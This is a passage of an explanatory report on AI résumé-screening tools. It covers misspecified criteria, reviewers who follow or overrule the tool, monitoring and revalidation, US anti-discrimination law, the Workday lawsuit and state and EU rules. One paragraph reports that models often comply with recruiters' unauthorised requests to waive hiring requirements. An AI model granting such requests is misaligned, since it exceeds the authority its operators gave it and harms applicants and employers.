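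Vendors can change the configuration without telling operators. Suppose the model's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The centre's cut-off of 78 then passes 21% of applicants. If a replacement model scores the same people four points higher on average, 34% pass. An operator would probably notice the longer list. If the new model passed the same number of people but chose different ones, perhaps nobody would notice.

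Operators make changes too. After a month of long queues, a recruiter might add "comfortable in a fast-paced environment" to the prompt, which would restore the preference for speed that the manager had removed. Recruiters can also ask a model to waive a requirement without the authority to do so. Roy and colleagues found that explicit permission rules could cut compliance with such requests from about 65% to 1%.

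Sometimes the vendor gives the software a new task. A product that ranked applicants last year may now reject or write to them on its own. The old results don't cover that wider role, and none of the 40 works Zhao and Wei reviewed establishes that AI can safely make the final employment decision.

The job itself may also change. Suppose 70 of every 100 tickets are password resets and 30 are unfamiliar faults. If the centre introduces a chatbot that handles 60 of the resets, agents are left with 40 tickets, and the share that are unfamiliar faults rises from 30% to 75%. A study of who did well at the old job could be a poor guide to who will do well at the new one. Giving agents an AI assistant could have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues cite field evidence that such an assistant raised productivity in customer support by amounts that depended on workers' experience and skill, so it may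 also change how much those qualities matter in a new hire.

### When reviewers follow the tool

The common safeguard is to have a person review the tool's recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how independent this review is by analysing the choices of 528 online participants in the United States who screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Four candidates were qualified and had about equally good résumés. Two of them were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified.

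For high-paid jobs, participants who saw no recommendations favoured White candidates 49% of the time. The rate rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the two non-White candidates. Under milder bias, modelled on the behaviour of real systems, participants followed the AI almost exactly, favouring White candidates 75% of the time when the AI did so about 74% of the time.

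Hiring experience made no significant difference. Even participants who considered the recommendations poor moved towards them in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes, but the test addresses racial bias and would not help a reviewer question a preference for speed.

Following the AI didn't lower the quality of these participants' choices, because the qualified candidates were equally good. They might have resisted a recommendation to interview someone obviously worse. However, they picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, in 15% of all rounds. The analysis excluded those rounds, but they suggest that people with a minute per résumé miss quite large problems. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that policies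 calling for a human in the loop don't go far enough.

### When reviewers overrule it

Reviewers who do disagree with a tool aren't necessarily right. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test was a questionnaire that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. With the test in place, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants.

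The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for the quality of the applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test didn't capture, those who made more of them should have hired better people. Early departures matter in these jobs because the median worker stays only 99 days and spends weeks of that in paid training.

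The study wasn't an experiment. Because the data don't include job offers, a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have made exceptions. The researchers also checked whether managers were choosing workers who would leave sooner but produce more. They found no sign of this at the companies that recorded output per hour.

The study supports deferring to a test that predicts something the employer wants, but not to a prompt that nobody has validated. Even this test had a narrow use. Among workers whose jobs had ended, green ones had stayed 12 days longer than yellow ones, and yellow ones 18 days longer than red ones. Output per hour was similar for all three colours. The comparison covers only people whom managers hired, so the test may have predicted output better among applicants. Still, a company that mainly wanted faster workers would have had little reason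 to trust the colours, and its managers might have been right to ignore them.

A reviewer helps most when they have relevant information that the tool lacks. A support-centre manager can get such information by phoning an applicant and asking how they would trace a fault, but gets very little from rereading the same résumé with the tool's score at the top.

### What reviewers cannot see

Suppose 200 people apply for two vacancies, and 30 of them are excellent at diagnosing faults. The tool passes 20 people, including five of the 30. A careful reviewer finds five excellent candidates for two jobs and reasonably concludes that the tool works. The other 25 excellent applicants are among the 180 whose résumés nobody opens, so reviewing the shortlist more carefully would not reveal them.

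A reviewer who shares the operator's mistake won't find it, even with access to every application. A recruiter who also thinks that fast agents are good agents might accept 95% of the speed prompt's recommendations, but that rate would show only that the recruiter agrees with the prompt's criterion.

### Monitoring that could reveal a wrong target

None of these studies tested a way to monitor a tool for misspecification, but they suggest what monitoring would require. The most direct check is to have people review a random sample of the applicants the tool rejected. The centre could mix 60 of them with 60 who passed, remove the scores, and ask experienced agents which applicants they would interview. The operator shouldn't take part, and the agents should have a description of the work instead of the operator's requirements.

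Suppose the agents would interview 30 of the passed applicants and nine of the 60 rejected ones. The tool's choices partly match the agents' own, but it also rejects some people they want. If the centre rejects 1,800 people a year, this result suggests that about 270 of them are people the agents would interview, with a plausible range of roughly 150 to 470. What the nine have in common may identify the faulty setting. If most of them closed few tickets because they worked on difficult faults, the objective probably rewards speed again. Even if the agents had chosen none of the 60, the tool could still have been rejecting up to about 90 people a year whom they would interview.

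The agents would read the same AI-polished text as the tool, so a live exercise would be a stronger test. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests live tests for higher-value jobs, and short contracts in which someone does the first 10% of the work before getting the rest. The centre could also hire a few low-scored applicants who do well and track their results.

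The centre should also track outcomes that the tool was not set to favour, as Hoffman and colleagues did with output per hour. Suppose agents closed 40 tickets a day before the centre used the speed prompt, and 15% of those tickets came back. The agents it hired with the prompt close 50 a day, but 35% come back. Tickets closed have risen by 25%, but tickets that stay closed have fallen from 34 a day to 32.5. The centre should compare new and old agents in the same months and on the same queues, or it may blame the tool for results caused by harder tickets. The sample is still small even with thousands of tickets per agent, because the tool selects agents and there are only 20 new ones a year.

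These comparisons need a record of which configuration scored each applicant. The record should include the model version, the full prompt, the weights, the cut-off, any rejection rules and the output format, as well as who changed what and why. Without it, a centre that made 60 hires in three years using six prompts would be unable to tell which prompt was used to select each person.

Rescoring a fixed set of old applications can reveal changes within minutes. The centre could score 200 of them twice with the current configuration, to see how much the shortlist varies by chance, and once with the new one. If the two current shortlists of 20 share 18 names but the new one shares only 11 with either, the update has changed the objective. The new objective may be better, but the old evidence no longer applies. The centre should regularly add recent applications to the set, because old ones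 can't show how a model treats new styles of writing.

The centre should decide in advance which events require it to validate the tool again:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model or output format | Rescore the fixed set, compare the shortlists and reset the cut-off |
| Someone changes a requirement, weight or rejection rule | Have another person check the change against the job analysis, then rescore |
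| The share of applicants who pass changes, but the settings haven't | Read recent applications for signs that applicants have adapted |
| Agents get different tasks or new software | Repeat the job analysis and reconsider the criterion |
| Blind reviewers want rejected applicants almost as often as passed ones | Stop automatic rejection until the centre finds the cause |
| Tickets closed rise while lasting fixes fall | Review the criterion and every requirement related to speed |

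Numerical triggers need to allow for chance. If 10% of applicants normally pass and 200 apply, a pass rate anywhere from 6% to 14% would be unremarkable. If the trigger were set at 12%, people would often investigate problems that didn't exist, and would soon start ignoring it.

Someone other than the operator should have the authority to act on these triggers. A manager who still believes that fast agents are good agents could blame a fall in lasting fixes on poor training or unusually difficult customers, and in any one month that explanation might be right.

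## What law and professional standards require

The support centre can revalidate its tool for any reason, but American federal law requires it to do so only because of adverse impact, and in 2026 the government began to weaken that requirement. Some cities and states and the European Union have added duties for employers that screen with AI. Most of these duties concern discrimination and transparency, so an employer can meet nearly all of them with a tool that picks the wrong people.

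### Griggs and the duty to validate

The duty to validate comes from Griggs v. Duke Power, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required new workers in every department except its lowest-paid one to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company had never studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted good work. It believed they would generally improve its workforce, but white employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma requirement were doing well.

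The Court ruled against the company under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. It held that a requirement that excludes more members of one race than of another can be unlawful even if the employer means no harm, unless the requirement is related to the job. It wrote that tests "must measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Duke Power's diploma requirement was a misspecified proxy, much like the support centre's ticket speed, and in both cases a manager believed the proxy would generally produce better workers.

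Four years later, in Albemarle Paper v. Moody, the Court applied similar scrutiny to the criterion. A paper company had validated its tests against supervisors' rankings of employees, but the Court found the study inadequate because nobody could tell which aspects of the work the supervisors had ranked.

Four federal agencies turned these ideas into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The Guidelines include a rough test called the four-fifths rule, under which agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to the support centre, and the tool passes 15 women and 20 men. The ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold. If the tool had passed one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 16 / 19, or 0.84, which is above it. Because a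 difference of one or two people can change the result when numbers are this small, the Guidelines also provide for considering statistical significance.

An employer whose screen has adverse impact has to stop using it, change it or show that it is valid. The Guidelines accept criterion-related, content and construct evidence of validity. Under them, evidence good enough for a pass-or-fail screen may not justify ranking people by score, which is what most AI tools do.

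Even a validation study that follows the Guidelines could fail to reveal the manager's mistake. The Guidelines let employers use some criteria, including production rate and length of service, without a full job analysis if they can show that the criterion matters in their workplace. Tickets closed per shift is a production rate, so a manager who sincerely believed in speed might persuade an agency that this measure mattered, then validate the speed prompt against it.

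Congress wrote the current burdens of proof for disparate impact, the legal term for adverse impact, into Title VII in 1991. An applicant who sues must first show that a particular hiring practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The first step is difficult for someone who has never seen the tool's settings, although the law lets a court treat a hiring process as one practice when its parts can't be analysed separately.

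### When a useless proxy triggers nothing

The Guidelines explicitly don't require a validity study when there is no adverse impact, so even a tool that chose applicants by the last digit of their phone numbers probably wouldn't need one. If the support centre's speed prompt passes 15% of every group, the centre doesn't have to justify using it, even though a better prompt would more than double the improvement in lasting fixes.

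There is a reasonable argument for this gap, since Title VII is a law against discrimination and an employer that hires the wrong people is hurt by its own mistake. But rejected applicants also lose something, and the employer may not notice its own losses. SHRM found that many employers don't formally measure the success of their AI investments.

The law covers some harm that the four-fifths rule misses. The Guidelines apply to race, sex and ethnic group, but the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts requirements that screen out people with disabilities, unless those requirements are job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant who uses a screen reader and takes longer over each ticket could therefore challenge a speed requirement without comparing the pass rates of two large groups.

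### The Justice Department's opinion

In February 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, asked the Justice Department whether disparate-impact liability was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, answered on June 9 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office's opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind courts.

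The opinion's central argument is that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to discriminate. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit may adjust its hiring to balance the numbers. The main example is Ricci v. DeStefano, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that New Haven, Connecticut, had unlawfully discriminated when it threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better.

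To avoid finding Title VII unconstitutional, the Office of Legal Counsel reads it as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. This leads to three limits:

- An employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose.
- An applicant has to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- An applicant also has to identify an alternative that has less impact and works equally well for the employer.

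On this reading, aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school diplomas are presumed to be job-related. Only practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.

In Part IV of the opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel applies this reasoning to the Guidelines' validation rules and finds them unlawful. Title VII doesn't mention validation studies, yet the Guidelines make them the main way to defend a practice. Under the Guidelines, employers should also find out which part of the hiring process caused a disparity, although the statute gives that job to the person suing. The Office counts 34 items that the Guidelines label "essential" in a report on a criterion-related validity study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. It considers these rules incomprehensible to a typical employer and mentions a popular 192-page guide to them.

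After paying for the study, an employer may also have to pay to defend it in court. The opinion predicts that employers will instead avoid new hiring methods or quietly balance their hiring numbers. It also disputes that employers without adverse impact are spared the burden, because they often can't know whether they have any until they analyse their hiring by race and sex. In its view, the rules therefore bring race into almost every hiring decision.

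The complaint about complexity is fair. Few operators could produce a report with 34 required items, and many of those items would not help them notice that they had chosen the wrong goal. But the standard the opinion puts in place of the Guidelines would catch almost no misspecification, because wrong proxies usually seem plausible. For example, it is reasonable to want a support agent with "high-volume queue experience" or an unbroken employment history.

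The rule on alternatives makes such a proxy even harder to challenge. Suppose applicants prove that the prompt asking for experience with unfamiliar faults has less adverse impact than the speed prompt and finds agents whose fixes last. The centre could answer that it wants speed, since the Office of Legal Counsel gives employers wide latitude to define their own goals. The applicants would also lose if their evidence on effectiveness were debatable, and by the earlier calculation they would need about 210 agents to distinguish the two prompts with any confidence.

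### The case for asking employers to prove it

SIOP's *Principles* call for evidence to support every use of a score, whether or not any group does worse.

| Standard | When an employer has to justify a screen | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines (1978) | When the screen has adverse impact | Validity, documented in detail |
| Office of Legal Counsel (2026) | When someone proves that a specific practice caused a disparity | A plausible link to a valid business purpose |
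| SIOP's *Principles* (2018) | Whenever it uses the score | Theory and evidence that support that use |

The psychologists' strongest evidence against a presumption is that plausible requirements vary so much in how well they predict performance. By the estimates of Sackett and colleagues, the presumption looks reasonable for job knowledge tests and mental ability tests, both on the opinion's list. But a presumption applies equally to unstructured interviews, which predict performance much less well, and to years of experience, which barely predicts it at all. Most managers would probably call both obviously relevant.

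In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the question under the Civil Rights Act is the same for every screening device: whether it measures what the job requires. She thinks the question matters more with AI because these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain.

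The statute's wording also gives opponents an argument. In 1989 the Supreme Court left the final burden of proof with the person suing, but Congress overrode that part of the decision two years later, so the employer now has to "demonstrate" that its practice is job-related. A presumption in the employer's favour fits awkwardly with that change. The Office of Legal Counsel would reply that the employer still carries the burden, but that it is a light one because a heavier burden would raise constitutional problems. Courts will have to settle this, and the Supreme Court has so far left the constitutional question open.

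The 1978 Guidelines treat criterion-related, content and construct validity as separate kinds, each with its own paperwork, whereas SIOP treats them as different evidence for a single conclusion. Neither side has to defend the Guidelines as they stand. Someone could accept that they are out of date and still think an employer should be able to show why its screen makes sense.

### What federal agencies have changed since June

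The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal government, acted first on the Guidelines. Its interim rule removed all references to them from its regulations and took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM dropped the validation rules but still requires federal hiring methods to be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis, so agencies are still expected to study a job before they screen people for it. The interim rule has limited practical effect on private employers.

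The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines altogether. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two steps. The first would rescind the interpretive rules on validation, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect in January 2027. The second, which must first go through public comment, would end the duty to keep validation records and data on selection by race, sex and ethnicity. By October, the first step had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Guidelines remain in place until a final rule takes effect.

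The commission has held two similar votes. In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commission considers these data unnecessary for enforcing the law. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Rejecting everyone with a record is one of the easiest rules for an operator to switch on.

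The National Law Review article warns employers not to stop validating if the Guidelines are rescinded, because rescission wouldn't change Title VII. Applicants could still sue over disparate impact, and states could still enforce their own laws. Employers would lose an accepted method of defending themselves but still face liability. Judges may also continue to treat the old validation principles as persuasive, and an employer that had thrown away its records would have no evidence to show them.

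The support centre therefore has a weaker legal reason to keep evidence than it did in 2025, but it could still face a private lawsuit years from now, under a different administration's reading of the law.

### Whether the vendor or the employer answers for the settings

Mobley v. Workday is the main American test of who is responsible when AI screening of job applicants goes wrong. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that its software screened him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the work of rejecting applicants to it.

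The following May, Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that the claims under California law survived because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

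On November 10 Workday asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. The plaintiffs challenge three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the employer's record of the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It adds that recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions, so a court could judge responsibility only job by job.

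Workday also argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people. Of the roughly 600 employers named in their declarations, 112 had enabled one of the features. Applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from those employers as from the rest.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds because a rejected applicant gets the same email whether software put the application at the bottom of a list or a recruiter read it carefully. To learn whether the features made a difference, someone would have to compare rejection rates for similar applicants with and without the features. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages, so their expert didn't analyse age. Bot Mutiny stresses that these are one party's arguments and that the court has made no findings on them.

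The point about configuration is stronger, because it matches how these products work. Two customers can use the same software with opposite settings, and a vendor can't know that one of them has chosen the wrong goal. But if every case depends on a particular job's settings, each applicant would need evidence about a configuration that only the employer and the vendor can see. An individual lawsuit over one job would rarely be worth the expense of getting that evidence.

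Vendors still decide which settings exist, and some also draft the criteria. If the support-centre manager accepts a vendor's draft that gives speed a weight of 60, the manager and the vendor have both contributed to the error. It would be sensible to hold the vendor responsible for how accurately the tool carries out its settings and for the suggestions it makes, and the employer responsible for the goal. Courts haven't adopted that division. Judge Lin will hear Workday's motion on March 9, 2027.

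Whatever the judge decides, the case may reveal little about whether the tools select good workers, because the hearing concerns whether people can sue together. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't cover the age claim either. Under federal age law, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is an easier standard to meet than business necessity. Closing tickets quickly might qualify as such a factor, even without evidence that speed helps customers.

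### What cities, states and the EU ask of employers

Local laws are stricter than federal law about notice, records and bias, but they rarely ask for evidence that high scorers do better work.

| Place | Timing | Main duty for the employer | Does it ask for evidence of validity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice to applicants | No |
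| California, civil rights rules | In force since October 2025 | No discrimination through automated systems; records kept for four years | Only as a defence |
| California, privacy rules | Duties for automated decisions start in January 2027 | Risk assessment, notice, and an opt-out with exceptions | Partly, under one exception |
| Colorado, law as passed in 2024 | Postponed in 2025 until June 30, 2026 | Yearly impact assessment, notice, appeal | It asks for performance measures but doesn't specify which |
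| Connecticut, SB 5 | In effect since October 2026 | No use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim | No |
| EU AI Act | Originally due in August 2026 | Trained human oversight, monitoring, logs, notice | The provider has to test accuracy |

New York's bias audit is the most specific of these duties. An independent auditor calculates each group's adverse impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most-selected group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing a ratio of 0.50, although the result could help someone sue under another law.

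An employer that has never used a tool can also rely on an audit of data from the vendor's other customers, who may have used different settings. The support centre could therefore publish a good ratio based on companies that screened for diagnostic experience, then screen its own applicants for speed.

Enforcement is another weakness. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

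California doesn't require a bias audit, but its civil rights rules make testing for bias relevant evidence when somebody sues, including how recent and thorough the tests were and what the employer did about the results. An employer that doesn't test therefore takes a legal risk. The state's privacy rules come closer to addressing validity. They apply to larger businesses whose software replaces or largely replaces human decisions. Such an employer needn't offer applicants an opt-out if it uses the software only to assess their ability to do the job and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on this exception would have to consider whether its tool works, but could still use the wrong criterion to decide.

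Colorado's law, as written in 2024, requires employers to write an assessment covering a tool's purpose, its risk of discrimination, how they measure its performance, and its limitations. Legislators postponed the law to reconsider it, so employers there should check the current text. Such an assessment could help catch misspecification, because a manager who has to write "to find agents who solve customers' problems" next to "we measure tickets closed" might notice the mismatch. But the manager could also write "to find fast agents", which fits the measure and hides the problem, so the assessment is most useful if someone else reads it.

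Under Connecticut's rule, an employer accused of discrimination can't defend itself by blaming the AI. According to Mills, this is the strictest employer-liability provision of any state so far. Combined with Workday's argument that customers control the features, it would leave the employer with most of the responsibility.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for an AI system between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, usually the employer. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates counts as high-risk under the Act. Providers must manage risks, document the system and test its accuracy before they sell it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is in use. They must also make sure any input data they control is relevant to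 the system's purpose. Most private employers don't have to carry out the Act's separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which mainly covers public bodies and services.

The Act's division of duties between provider and employer leaves a gap, because a provider tests its product before the sale and can't test a requirement that a manager types in six months later. The Act does cover the common shortcut of screening applicants with a general-purpose chatbot. An employer that does this may take on the provider's duties, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them until December 2027 at the latest.

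### What psychologists' standards add

SIOP's *Principles* apply to any score that influences a selection decision, which would include a percentage of criteria met or a "strong match" label. They set no threshold for adverse impact and don't list the software they cover. They are professional guidance for people trained in validation, and most operators have probably never heard of them. SIOP doesn't present them as an interpretation of the law, and nobody fines an employer for ignoring them.

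In January 2023 SIOP published recommendations on AI-based assessments, which apply the same standards to newer tools. They call for five things:

- scores that are fair and unbiased;
- content and scoring that are clearly related to the job;
- scores that accurately predict later performance or another relevant outcome;
- consistent scores that measure job-related characteristics;
- documentation of every decision about development, validation and scoring, so that others can check it.

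A bias audit covers part of the first item. Only the second and third items could expose the support centre's mistake, and no law in the table clearly requires both. The fifth would at least record who decided that speed mattered, and why.

SIOP wrote these recommendations mainly for assessments that specialists develop and validate before handing them over for use. With a prompt-based tool, however, the operator finishes the design and may later change it. Someone would have to repeat the relevant checks after each important change, but the vendor's psychologists and the employer's manager may both think that isn't their job.

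### Whether small employers can afford it

Most small employers can't do full validation when it requires a criterion-related study. The support centre, for example, would need almost ten years of hires to detect a correlation of 0.20. A rule that made every employer run such a study before using a screen would in practice ban small employers from screening, or drive them back to unstructured interviews and instinct, which they can't validate either.

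The Office of Legal Counsel fairly describes how demanding a full validation study is, but the Guidelines have never made one the only option. They accept studies of similar jobs elsewhere and encourage employers to carry out studies together. When formal validation isn't feasible, they let an employer justify a procedure in other ways or reduce its adverse impact. They also simplify record-keeping for employers with fewer than 100 employees.

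Content evidence is much cheaper, and whether it is worth buying depends mainly on how many people an employer hires. Suppose a consultant would charge $15,000 for a job analysis and a panel review of the settings. On the earlier figures, replacing the speed prompt with the better one would be worth about $88,000 in the first year to a centre that hires 20 agents, so the review would pay for itself if it had about a 17% chance of finding the mistake. A shop that hires one person a year would gain only about $4,400, which is less than the consultant's fee even if the review were certain to find the mistake.

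That shop could still ask two experienced employees what the job involves before it writes any requirements, which takes an hour. It could also read every application and use the tool only to decide which to read first, because an employer needs less evidence to support a screening tool that decides less on its own.

Vendors can spread the cost of a job analysis further. One analysis for support agents, with tested settings for several versions of the job, would serve hundreds of small customers that couldn't each pay for their own. Each employer would still have to choose the version that matched its work. But a manager choosing between "password resets" and "unfamiliar faults" would at least be making a decision about the job, which managers didn't have to do to fill in the box marked "required skills".
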